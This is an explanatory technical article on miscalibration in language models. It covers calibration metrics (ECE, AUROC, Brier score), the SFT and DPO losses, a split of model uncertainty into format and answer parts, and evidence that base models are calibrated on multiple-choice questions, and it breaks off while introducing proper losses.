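# Sources of miscalibration in language models after supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation

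## Calibration, supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation

Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days is calibrated if rain falls on about seventy of them. Similarly, a language model is calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Developers first train a base model to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. They then train it further to be an assistant, usually by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example responses followed by preference optimisation, often direct preference optimisation (DPO). This later training makes models more useful but tends to disturb their calibration.

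### Reading confidence from probabilities

A language model works on tokens, i.e. short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word, a bracket or a single letter. Given the text so far, the network computes one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p(k) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of token $k$, and the sum in the denominator runs over the tokens under consideration, normally the whole vocabulary. To write a reply, the model picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and computes a new distribution.

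For an open question it is hard to say what probability the model gives to an answer, since the same answer can take many wordings. Multiple-choice questions largely remove the difficulty, which is why most research on the subject uses them. The usual test bed is MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects. A researcher gives the model a prompt of this kind:

```
What is the capital of Australia?
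(A) Sydney
(B) Canberra
(C) Melbourne
(D) Perth
Answer: (
```

The researcher then reads the next-token probabilities without having the model generate more text. The letter with the highest probability counts as the model's answer, and that probability as its confidence. If the logits of A, B, C and D are 2, 3, 1 and 0, a softmax over these four gives 0.24, 0.64, 0.09 and 0.03, so the answer is B with a confidence of 0.64.

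Small differences in calibration between studies are weak evidence, because details of the procedure can change the result considerably. *Mind the Gap* (2025) takes the softmax over the option letters alone, so that the four probabilities add up to one. He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, instead take the top letter's probability over the whole vocabulary. If the model puts half of its probability on tokens other than the four letters, the second convention turns the 0.64 above into 0.32, although the model's relative preference between Sydney and Canberra is the same. Results can also depend on a space. After a prompt that ends with "Answer:", the letter D may follow as a bare "D" or as a "D" with a space in front, and in Llama 3.1 these are two unrelated tokens, numbers 35 and 423. *Mind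 the Gap* compared both versions on MMLU. For the 8-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1, moving the space into the letter's token raised accuracy from 61.5% to 63.9% and cut the calibration error from 2.6 to 0.5 percentage points.

A more serious worry is that the first token's probabilities may not match the written answer in tuned models, meaning base models after SFT, preference optimisation or both. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared the two in instruction-tuned models and found a severe mismatch. Such a model may open with a phrase like "Sure" and name its choice later. Ending the prompt with an opening bracket reduces the problem by making a letter the natural next token, but the resulting probability still describes the model at only one position in the text, and a user may never see the reply that begins there.

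A model can also state its confidence in words, for example by writing that it is 80% sure. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, distinguish this stated confidence from token probabilities, because a model can be well calibrated in one and badly calibrated in the other. They point out that users mostly rely on the statements. This section covers confidence read from probabilities, because the training losses act on these directly. Researchers need the logits to measure it, and makers of proprietary models generally do not release them in full. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also reviewed public reports on nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any. Most of the evidence therefore comes from models with open weights.

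### Expected calibration error

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the right answer and $\hat{P}$ the model's confidence. No finite test can check this condition directly, since two answers hardly ever have exactly the same confidence. The standard workaround is to sort the answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence and to compare confidence with accuracy inside each. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bin:

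$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $M$ is the number of bins, $n$ is the total number of answers, $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, and $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in that set. The accuracy $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of answers in the bin that are right, and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is the mean confidence of the answers in the bin. He et al. use ten bins.

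Take ten answers. The model gives five of them with confidence 0.9, and four of these are right, so the accuracy is 0.8 and the gap 0.1. It gives the other five with confidence 0.6, and two are right, which makes an accuracy of 0.4 and a gap of 0.2. Each group holds half of the answers:

$$\text{ECE} = 0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.15$$

Because the formula takes absolute values, the figure of 0.15 would be the same for a model that was too timid by the same amounts. The direction has to come from the averages: a mean confidence of 0.75 against an accuracy of 0.60, which is overconfidence. (Ten answers are of course far too few to judge a real model. One lucky guess moves the accuracy of a group of five by 0.2.)

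### What ECE leaves out

ECE depends on where the bins lie. Suppose a model gives five answers with confidence 0.75, all of them right, and five with confidence 0.65, of which two are right. A single bin from 0.6 to 0.8 has a mean confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.70, so the ECE is zero. Splitting the bin at 0.7 gives a gap of 0.25 in each half. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that, given enough data, this kind of cancellation can make binning understate the true error but never overstate it. On an image classifier whose probabilities they had already corrected, the usual 15 bins showed an error of about 0.02, and finer bins showed at least twice as much. Some recent work, such as *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026), smooths the data instead of binning them, but ECE with ten or fifteen bins is still the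 usual measure.

A low ECE also does not make confidence useful. A model that gave every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy, would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence would not help tell right answers from wrong ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence does this. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as the chance of winning a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. Ties count as half a win, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect ranking. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so a model that inflates them all without changing their order can become badly overconfident and keep the same AUROC.

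The Brier score is sensitive to both properties. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome,

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{p}_i - o_i)^2$$

where $\hat{p}_i$ is the confidence of answer $i$ and $o_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. The three measures come apart on the first ten answers above, if one keeps the answers and changes only the confidences attached to them:

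| Confidence given to the two groups | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 (the original) | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.225 |
| 0.6 for every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.240 |
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.200 |

The second row has a perfect ECE and the worst Brier score of the three. From the first row to the third, the ranking is unchanged and only the calibration improves. The Brier score falls by 0.025, which is exactly the mean squared gap between confidence and accuracy in the first row. This is an instance of a general rule, which Kumar and colleagues restate, that the Brier score is the squared calibration error plus a term for how sharply the confidences separate the cases.

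Confidence signals from real models can also have similar ECEs but different resolution, which is the extent to which accuracy differs between high-confidence and low-confidence answers. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three ways of obtaining confidence from a model and found ECEs between 0.036 and 0.043, too close to tell apart. The signal based on the model's behaviour had more than double the resolution of the confidence the model stated in words. The three signals were measured on somewhat different sets of questions, which weakens the comparison a little.

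Papers also differ in which answers they include when computing ECE. He and colleagues use only the top answer, whereas *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) counts each of the four options as a separate prediction with its own confidence. The second method is stricter in one respect because it also tests the small probabilities, and a doctor would want a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer to mean 10%. But when the four probabilities sum to one, mean confidence and mean accuracy over all options are both 0.25 by construction. Overconfidence then shows up only within the bins, and the ECE is not comparable with one computed on top answers.

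### Supervised fine-tuning

In SFT the model learns to imitate. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, describes the stage as teaching the question-and-answer format through preselected examples. Each training item is a prompt $x$ with a response $y$ made up of the tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

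Here $\theta$ is the model's adjustable parameters, and $p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives to the $t$-th token of the response after the prompt $x$ and the earlier response tokens $y_{<t}$. Logarithms are natural. Training changes $\theta$ to lower the average loss over many items, which raises the probability of the given responses. The loss has the same form as the one used to train the base model, but the text is different and the sum covers only the response tokens.

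For a training item, take the question about Australia with a prompt that now stops at "Answer:" and the response "(B)". Suppose that the response splits into three tokens, and that the model gives the opening bracket a probability of 0.3, the letter B after it 0.64 and the closing bracket 0.99. The loss is

$$-\log 0.3 - \log 0.64 - \log 0.99 \approx 1.20 + 0.45 + 0.01 = 1.66$$

The largest part comes from the bracket, because at this point the model has more to learn about opening its reply with a bracket than about Canberra. A single training step affects both.

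### Direct preference optimisation

Preference optimisation uses comparisons in which people, or another model, mark the better of two responses to the same prompt. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate reward model to predict these judgements, then tune the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. A penalty keeps the tuned model close to its starting point. It equals a coefficient $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the tuned model's probability distribution has moved from the original.

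Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the reward model. Under the RLHF objective, they showed, the best possible model gives each response a probability proportional to

$$p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $r(x,y)$ the reward for response $y$. One can solve this for the reward. It comes out as $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the new probability to the old one, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone and cancels when two responses to one prompt are compared. The language model's own probabilities can therefore stand in for the reward. Rafailov and colleagues put them into the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula in which the chance that a judge prefers one item to another depends on the difference between their rewards, and arrived at the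 DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $D$ is the set of comparisons, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The preferred response is $y_w$ and the rejected one is $y_l$ (for "win" and "lose"). The model being trained is $p_\theta$. The logistic function $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The expression inside $\sigma$ is $\beta$ times the preference margin, which is how much more the tuned model favours the preferred response over the rejected one than the reference model does, in log-probability.

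The reference model is a frozen copy, normally of the model after SFT. At the start of training, $p_\theta$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ are identical, so the margin is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69, for every pair. The loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two responses change relative to the reference model. A model can therefore lower the loss and still give the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one, if the reference model gave the rejected response a much higher probability to begin with.

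A training item for DPO might be the same question with "(B)" as the preferred response and "It's (A)" as the rejected one. Suppose the reference model gives "(B)" a probability of 0.19, the product of the three token probabilities in the SFT example, and gives "It's (A)" a probability of 0.02. Training then doubles the first probability to 0.38 and cuts the second to a quarter of its value, 0.005. The margin is $\log 2 + \log 4 = \log 8$, or about 2.08. With $\beta = 0.1$, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, the loss for this pair falls from 0.69 to 0.59. With $\beta = 0.5$, their setting for summarising text, it falls to 0.30.

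So the smaller $\beta$ is, the further the model has to move from the reference for the same reduction in loss. According to Lambert, $\beta$ controls how freely the model can move from its starting point to increase reward, with larger values keeping it closer. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, tried values from 0.1 down to 0.005 on two models with 7 billion parameters. Scores on a test of instruction-following peaked at 0.01 for one model and 0.02 for the other. At 0.005, the first model got worse and the second broke down altogether. Smaller values also left more tokens with probabilities far from those of the reference model, which hints that $\beta$ may affect calibration.

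Base models often give calibrated probabilities to the letters of a multiple-choice question, while tuned models are usually overconfident. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found this again in 2026 for all six open models they tested. He and colleagues note that the data used to tune the models they studied contain little of the knowledge that MMLU tests. But a model trained on an example such as "(B)" learns both a form of reply and an answer, and the overconfidence could come from either.

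## Format uncertainty and answer uncertainty

Replies to a multiple-choice question can differ in format, as "(A)" and "It's (A)" do, or in the answer they give, as "(A)" and "(B)" do. He et al. divide a model's uncertainty in the same way. Format uncertainty is how the model spreads its probability over ways of phrasing a reply, and answer uncertainty is how it spreads its probability over the candidate answers within one format. Graders check only which option a reply names, so accuracy depends on the answer alone, whereas the probability of a particular reply depends on both its format and its answer.

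### Splitting the probability of a reply

Let $x$ be the prompt, $y$ a complete response and $F$ the format of that response. He et al. assume that every response to a given prompt has exactly one format, so $p(F \mid x, y) = 1$ and $p(F' \mid x, y) = 0$ for every other format $F'$.

The derivation starts by adding up the ways in which the model could arrive at $y$, one for each format:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{F'} p(y \mid x, F')\,p(F' \mid x)$$

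Bayes' rule gives the first factor in each term:

$$p(y \mid x, F') = \frac{p(F' \mid x, y)\,p(y \mid x)}{p(F' \mid x)}$$

By the assumption, the numerator is zero for every format except $F$. (A model that is writing a full sentence cannot produce the bare reply "(A)".) Only one term of the sum survives:

$$p(y \mid x) = \underbrace{p(y \mid x, F)}_{\text{answer}}\;\underbrace{p(F \mid x)}_{\text{format}}$$

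The format factor is the total probability of all responses that have the format $F$. The equation holds for any model and does not imply that either factor is calibrated. He et al. separately assume that the answer factor of a large base model is calibrated. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the SFT loss also splits into a format part and an answer part, which lets an experimenter train one without the other.

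Suppose a prompt asks for Saturn's largest moon, lists Titan as option A and stops at "Answer:". The model opens its reply with a bracket with probability 0.3 and then picks A with probability 0.6. In all other cases it writes "It's" before the bracket and picks the letters in the same proportions. Leaving out the closing bracket, the probabilities are:

| Form of the reply | A | B | C | D | Total |
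|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens with the bracket | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.045 | 0.015 | 0.30 |
| Opens with "It's" | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.105 | 0.035 | 0.70 |
| Both | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

The raw probability of "(A" is 0.18, although the model's confidence in A is 0.6 whichever format it uses. If the model gives these numbers on a hundred questions and gets sixty right, its answers are perfectly calibrated, but a researcher who takes 0.18 as the confidence will find a gap of 0.42 and call the model badly underconfident. In-context examples that end in a bare "(A)" might raise the probability of the bracket to 0.95. The raw probability of "(A" would then rise to 0.57 and the gap would shrink to 0.03, even though the relative probabilities of Titan and the other moons had not changed.

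Format can also hide overconfidence. A model might give its top letter a probability of 0.9 after the bracket but be right only 60% of the time. If it opens with the bracket two times out of three, the raw probability is 0.6 and the measured calibration error is zero. Fine-tuning that only taught this model to use the bracket every time would appear to have ruined its calibration.

### Why the bracket matters

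In the reply "(A)", the two kinds of uncertainty fall on different tokens, as long as the tokeniser separates the bracket from the letter. The probability of the bracket after "Answer:" measures how strongly the model favours answering directly with a letter, so He et al. call the bracket the format identifier. The probability of A after "Answer: (" measures how strongly the model favours A as the answer. The MMLU prompts used by He et al. already end with the bracket, so their measurement excludes format uncertainty.

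When the answer is a bare "A", the probability of the first token depends on both the model's choice of format and its choice of answer. A probability of 0.18 could be 0.3 times 0.6, from a model that usually writes sentences but is fairly sure of Titan, or 0.9 times 0.2, from one that nearly always gives a letter but has little idea which is right. One can try to separate the two factors by dividing the probability of "A" by the total probability of the four letters. If that total is 0.30, the result is 0.18 / 0.30 = 0.6.

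This works only if an opening letter always stands for an option, but "A" is also an English word. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, give the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C". Suppose such sentences add 0.07 to the probability of the first token "A" in the Titan example and nothing to the other three letters. The probability of "A" is then 0.25, the total for the four letters is 0.37, and the recovered confidence is 0.68 instead of 0.60.

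Cappelletti and colleagues gauged how common the problem is by counting the different tokens that immediately followed an opening letter, relative to how often the model opened with a letter. A high ratio suggests that the letter was often part of a sentence. The ratio was 4.38 for the tuned 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on MMLU, and it fell to 0.05 when they started the model's reply with a fixed phrase leading up to the answer.

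Switching between the two styles can even reverse the direction of miscalibration. When He and colleagues wrapped their questions in a chat template (the markers that present a prompt as a dialogue), tuned models were underconfident with the bare letter and overconfident with the bracketed one.

### Raw and normalised confidence

The two conventions described earlier give raw confidence, over the whole vocabulary, and normalised confidence, over the option letters alone. The two should be close after the bracket, because few other tokens fit there, but they can be far apart directly after "Answer:" or at the start of an assistant's reply.

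Cappelletti and colleagues measured how often tuned models' most probable first token on MMLU was an option letter, with or without surrounding space. This happened on 9.5% of questions for Llama 3.1 8B, 10.7% for Phi-4 and 85.9% for Qwen 2 7B. Their fixed opening, "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:", raised the figures to 99.3%, 41.2% and 97.0%. Llama's letter probabilities were informative even without the fixed opening, when a letter was rarely the most probable first token. The most probable of the four letters was correct on 63.1% of questions, so raw confidence would have been a poor guide to how accurately the model could answer.

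Normalising removes the format factor, which multiplies the probabilities of all four letters equally, but the answer factor can still differ between formats. The fixed opening also raised Llama's accuracy among the four letters from 63.1% to 68.4%, so it changed some of the model's choices as well as the form of its answers. The space before the letter, which *Mind the Gap* varied, also affects calibration even after normalising. For the base version of Gemma 3 4B, moving the space into the letter's token cut the ECE from 7.4 to 1.7 percentage points. For the tuned version, the ECE was about 20.3 points either way, so this detail of format was not responsible for its miscalibration.

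A model's format factor can also rise while its accuracy falls. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, measured this factor as the total probability that a model gives to the listed answers. With one solved example in the prompt, showing the options raised this total substantially, but accuracy did not always rise. It dropped considerably for two models without fine-tuning, OPT 30B and GPT-3 curie.

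A third way to read confidence leaves the format to the model. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, let each model write its reply, searched the text for the chosen letter and took that letter's probability over the whole vocabulary at the point where it appeared. The format is set by then, so earlier uncertainty about it no longer lowers the number. If the search found no answer, they counted the reply as wrong with a confidence of zero. Such a reply adds nothing to the calibration error, because its confidence and accuracy are both zero. A model that often failed to answer could therefore look better calibrated than it was, though most of their models nearly always replied in the expected format.

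### Competition between wordings

Some earlier research scored the text of the options instead of their letters, and had a problem that resembles format uncertainty. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, asked what a person who wants to be submerged in water should use. The sensible option was "whirlpool bath", but a language model also gives probability to "bathtub", an equally good answer that was not listed, which leaves less for "whirlpool bath". They call this surface form competition. In another of their examples, GPT-3 correctly prefers "USA" to "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but prefers "Canada" if the other option reads "U.S. of A."

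That reversal shows how competition between wordings differs from format uncertainty. In the Titan example, the format factor multiplies the probabilities of all four letters by 0.3, so it lowers the raw confidence but leaves A on top. Competition between wordings lowers the probabilities of some options more than others, so it can change the answer. Using letters as answers mostly avoids this problem, since "B" has no everyday synonyms.

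Wiegreffe and colleagues worked out when competition cannot change the answer. If the model gives "whirlpool bath" 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, only 0.10 is left for all other strings. Even if all of them meant "puddle", its total would be 0.45, and "whirlpool bath" would still rank first. In general, the top option stays first if the probability outside the list is smaller than the gap between the top two options. When the prompt to an instruction-tuned model included the options and two solved examples, competition could have changed the answer in at most 5% of cases on each of the three datasets.

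### Preference for a letter

A model can still prefer one answer letter over the others when a bracket precedes the letter. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested Llama 30B on 1,000 MMLU questions, with each letter correct for 250 of them. The model chose A on 34.6% and D on 15.8%. Moving all the correct answers in MMLU to position A raised its accuracy from 53.1% to 68.2%, and moving them to D lowered it to 41.2%.

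They model the observed probability of a letter as a product:

$$p_{\text{observed}}(\text{letter}) \propto p_{\text{prior}}(\text{letter}) \times p_{\text{belief}}(\text{content of that option})$$

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.3 to the content of option A, 0.5 to B and 0.1 each to C and D, and its prior is 0.4 for the letter A and 0.2 for each of the other letters. The products are 0.12, 0.10, 0.02 and 0.02. After normalising, A gets 0.46 and B gets 0.38, so the model picks A even though it assigns a higher probability to the content of B.

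In He and colleagues' scheme, all of this is answer uncertainty, because it concerns the choice of a letter within one format. Changing the label style does not remove the letter preference. Zheng and colleagues measured how much GPT-3.5 Turbo's success at finding the right answer on MMLU varied with the answer's letter. The standard deviation was 5.5 points with plain letters and 8.1 with bracketed ones, and fell to 1.0 when they removed the labels and had the model write out the option. In-context examples do not reliably remove the preference either. Llama 30B avoided C without examples and favoured it with five. Asking each question several times with the options in different orders and averaging the results does help, because each option then appears under each letter. Without this step, higher confidence after fine-tuning could in principle come from a stronger letter preference rather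 than a stronger belief about the question.

### Data uncertainty and model uncertainty

Statisticians and machine-learning researchers more often divide uncertainty by its cause. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the observations, from epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the model that enough data could remove. These are also called data uncertainty and model uncertainty. *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (2018) adds distributional uncertainty, for inputs unlike anything in the training data.

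Format and answer uncertainty concern different parts of the reply, and each can come from inherent variability or missing knowledge. A model may be uncertain between A and B because the question is ambiguous or because it has never learnt the fact. It may be uncertain between "(A)" and "It's (A)" because people write both, and more data would not remove this uncertainty.

The formulas differ too. Entropy, written $H$, measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. Under the one-format assumption the total entropy of the reply splits exactly:

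$$H(y \mid x) = H(F \mid x) + \sum_F p(F \mid x)\,H(y \mid x, F)$$

For the table above, with natural logarithms, this is 1.67 = 0.61 + 1.06, and all three numbers come from the probabilities of a single model. A common formula for data and model uncertainty, which Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, discuss, looks similar:

$$H(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\bigl[H(y \mid x, \theta)\bigr] + I(y; \theta \mid x)$$

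The average is over many settings of the parameters $\theta$ that fit the training data. The last term, the mutual information, measures how much the predictions from those settings differ. An ordinary language model has only one setting, so its output probabilities alone do not show how much of the total uncertainty is model uncertainty.

Kirchhof and colleagues also argue that the division between data and model uncertainty is less clear than it looks. Suppose a learner has narrowed the possibilities to "certainly yes" and "certainly no". Its model uncertainty is at the maximum under one definition, because the two candidates disagree completely, but close to zero under another, because only two candidates remain. They cite experiments in which estimates of data and model uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so the two estimates measured nearly the same thing in practice.

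### Reasoning, refusals and hedges

Many replies are longer than "(A)" or "It's (A)". If the model reasons before it answers, one can treat "reasoning, then a letter" as the format. The answer probability then has to take in every line of reasoning $r$ that the model might have written:

$$p(a \mid x, F) = \sum_r p(r \mid x, F)\,p(a \mid x, F, r)$$

Suppose 60% of the model's lines of reasoning end in A and 40% in B, and that the model then assigns 98% probability to the letter it has argued for. Its overall probability for A is about 0.6. A researcher who reads the letter's probability after one line of reasoning finds 0.98, because the uncertainty was over which argument the model would generate earlier in the text.

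Measurements fit this account. *Mind the Gap* found that reasoning before answering raised the accuracy of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU from 63.9% to 70.1%, but also raised its ECE from 0.5 to 3.75 points. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) reports that models become more confident in their choice after reasoning, especially when the choice is wrong, and that confidence can rise even when the reasoning gives no useful guidance. It suggests this happens because the model predicts each token from the ones it has already written.

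A refusal has a format but no answer. Researchers can count it as a separate format, which leaves answer uncertainty undefined for that reply, or as a fifth candidate answer. The choice makes a considerable difference for some models. In *My Answer is C*, Llama 2 7B Chat's written replies refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, although its first-token probabilities could still yield a letter for each. The opinion surveys in the same paper also listed "Refused" as an option, so the model could refuse by choosing a letter or by writing a sentence. The researchers merged the two kinds of refusal.

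A grader can count a hedged answer such as "Probably (A), but (B) is possible" as A, as half an answer or as no answer, and the decomposition doesn't specify which. The word "probably" is part of the format but expresses doubt about the content. If a model tends to answer with a bare letter when its uncertainty is low and with a hedged sentence otherwise, its format helps predict whether the answer is right. Forcing every reply to begin with a bracket discards that information.

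### When the first token and the text disagree

*My Answer is C* found that the rate of mismatch between the first token and the written reply varied widely between models. On MMLU, when models were told to give only a single letter, the two differed on 51.4% of questions for Llama 2 7B Chat, 13.2% for the 70B version and 9.0% for Mixtral 8x7B. The 7B model's accuracy was 41.0% measured by the text and 34.9% by the first token. Its mismatch rate reached 66.2% on the opinion surveys. Refusals explained part of the mismatch, but a considerable share remained when they were excluded.

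The decomposition allows for such a mismatch. The normalised first-token probabilities describe the model's choice if it starts with a letter. The written reply usually comes from whatever format the model favours, and nothing requires the two answer distributions to agree. Suppose that the model in the Titan example still gives A 0.6 and B 0.2 after an opening bracket, but gives A 0.2 and B 0.7 after "It's". Over both formats,

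$$p(\text{A}) = 0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.32, \qquad p(\text{B}) = 0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.55$$

A researcher who supplies the bracket records answer A with a confidence of 0.6, while most users will see answer B. The model therefore has a separate answer uncertainty for each format, and may be calibrated in one but not in another.

The written answer also seems to be more stable. *My Answer is C* shuffled the options of the survey questions ten times, and in five of six models the text answers varied less than the first-token answers. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), tested a wider range of prompt changes and confirmed that text answers are more robust. Mistral was the only model in the follow-up whose first-token answers matched its text answers, and there the two were about equally robust. Measurements after a forced bracket are therefore most believable for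 models that would have answered with a letter anyway. Base models given several in-context examples are good candidates, while chat models that tend to open with a sentence are poor ones.

### Where the one-format assumption fails

A researcher can make the assumption true for complete replies by sorting them into groups that do not overlap, but the sorting is partly arbitrary. For example, "(A) The answer is Titan" opens with a letter and also contains a sentence, so the researcher has to decide which group it belongs to. A different decision changes the format factor and the answer factor, but not their product. Because the amount of format uncertainty depends on the list of formats used, no single amount is correct.

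The assumption fails for the beginnings of replies, which are what researchers measure. An opening "A" could be a bare letter or the start of a sentence, so more than one term of the original sum is nonzero. In the earlier example, the 0.25 for "A" was 0.18 from direct answers plus 0.07 from sentences. The bracket reduces this overlap but cannot rule it out, because a reply may begin "(B) is too small, so it must be (A)". The bracket's probability is a good estimate of the format factor only to the extent that such replies are rare.

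Format and answer uncertainty are even harder to separate in open-ended questions. "Titan", "Saturn's largest moon is Titan" and "Titan, which Huygens discovered in 1655" give the same answer, but no token marks where the format is settled and the choice of answer begins. Grouping free-text answers by meaning can recover a probability for Titan, but it provides no equivalent of the bracket to train or measure separately. He et al. write that it is unclear how to control the two uncertainties in open-ended question answering, and they offer their own training schemes only as a proof of concept.

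## Why base models give calibrated answer probabilities

Fine-tuning can only damage a model's answer uncertainty if that uncertainty was calibrated to begin with. He et al.'s central assumption (Assumption 4.1) is that a base model gives calibrated probabilities to the answer letters when it replies to a multiple-choice question directly with a letter. Their evidence comes mainly from MMLU, where in-context examples made base models far more likely to start their reply with a letter and brought their confidence close to their accuracy.

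Getting from that observation to the assumption takes an extra step. Write $S$ for the in-context examples, $F$ for the format of a direct letter and $a$ for the letter itself. The measured probability is

$$p(a \mid x, S) = p(a \mid x, S, F)\;p(F \mid x, S)$$

Good examples push the last factor close to 1, so the measured probability is close to $p(a \mid x, S, F)$. He et al. treat this as roughly equal to $p(a \mid x, F)$, which assumes that the examples fix the answer's format and barely change the relative probabilities of the options. If the examples also helped the model judge the options, good calibration with examples would be weak evidence of good calibration without them. Prompts that end in a bracket partly test this assumption, because they fix the format without examples. With these prompts, the difference in calibration error between prompts with and without examples was clearly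 smaller, as expected if the examples mainly affect format.

The evidence that base models are well calibrated is strongest for large models. He et al. tested base models on seven tasks, from specialist knowledge to film reviews, and the largest, Llama 2 70B, was the most consistently well calibrated. They warn that some base models may not be well calibrated across tasks.

### Lettered questions and the formats that broke calibration

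In contrast, the earlier paper *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) reported that models such as T5 were poorly calibrated on question answering even where they were accurate. Calibration improved when the researchers phrased each candidate answer in several ways, so part of the problem may have been that probability was split between different wordings of the same answer.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, avoided that competition by labelling the options (A), (B) and so on and having the model give only the label. They tested four of Anthropic's base models, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, on MMLU, all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG Bench, and three other benchmarks. In this format the largest models were well calibrated, usually even without in-context examples. Adding examples improved calibration further,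 and larger models were better calibrated in almost all cases.

The models could be well calibrated even on tasks they did poorly. LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, was hard for them, yet the large models' probabilities still matched how often they were right. Across the BIG Bench tasks, Kadavath et al. found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration error. However, it matters for Assumption 4.1 that they drew the in-context examples from the test sets themselves, and for BIG Bench from the same subtask. The examples therefore showed the model what kind of question to expect as well as how to reply.

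Small changes to the question could worsen calibration. It was worse, for example, in BIG Bench's default format, which lists the options without letters and has the model write out the full text of its choice. This failure doesn't count against the assumption, because it can be explained by the model splitting probability among different wordings of the same answer.

When Kadavath et al. replaced the last option of each question with "none of the above", accuracy on MMLU dropped very significantly and the probability of option D became much less well calibrated. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely, and twenty in-context examples did not help. The answer format was still a bracketed letter, so the fault lay in the base model's answer uncertainty. Assumption 4.1 is therefore not true of every possible multiple-choice question, though it may hold for the usual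 kind.

Kadavath et al. point out that an ordinary question only requires a model to compare several concrete options, whereas using "none of the above" properly requires it to judge whether each option is correct. But the same models did well when they were given one proposed answer and had to label it true or false. The largest model was well calibrated on this task except at extreme probabilities, where it was overconfident. Calibration got worse again when the model had generated the proposed answer itself. Without in-context examples, the probability of "true" then tended to be near 50% whether or not the answer was right, although adding examples improved this too.

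### What a proper loss rewards

These results show where base models are calibrated but not why. The usual explanation begins with the training loss. Cross-entropy, the loss for predicting the next token, is a proper loss: on average, only the true probabilities minimise it. Suppose that an answer is right 60% of the time and a model gives it probability $q$. The expected loss is

$$-0.6 \log q - 0.4 \log(1-q)$$

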